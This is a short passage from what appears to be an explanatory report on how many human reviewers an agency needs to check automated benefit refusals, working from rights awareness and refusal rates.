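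Requests may be few partly because people don't know they can make them. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority, published in April 2026, in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. If the agency's 1,500 requests all came from the three in five who knew, and the rest would ask as often once they knew, full awareness would raise requests to 2,500. The agency would then need seven reviewers for them instead of five. An organisation that plans its staffing around current requests is therefore assuming that some applicants will remain unaware of their rights.

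The most demanding arrangement is to review every refusal before it takes effect. Verdier's statement seems to require this of a company in Uber's position, and SB 947 comes close to requiring it for dismissals that rest mainly on software. The arrangement still allows a good deal of automation, because the model can approve applicants without a reviewer. Granting benefits also has legal effects, so the agency may need a law that authorises automatic approvals, but few people will contest an approval.

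Under this arrangement, the number of reviewers the agency needs depends on its refusal rate rather than on the share of ambiguous predictions. An agency that refused 5% of applicants would need 14 reviewers, and one that refused 60% would need 167, even if their models disagreed about the same number of people. Reviewers could still use disagreement between models to decide which refusals deserve the most time.
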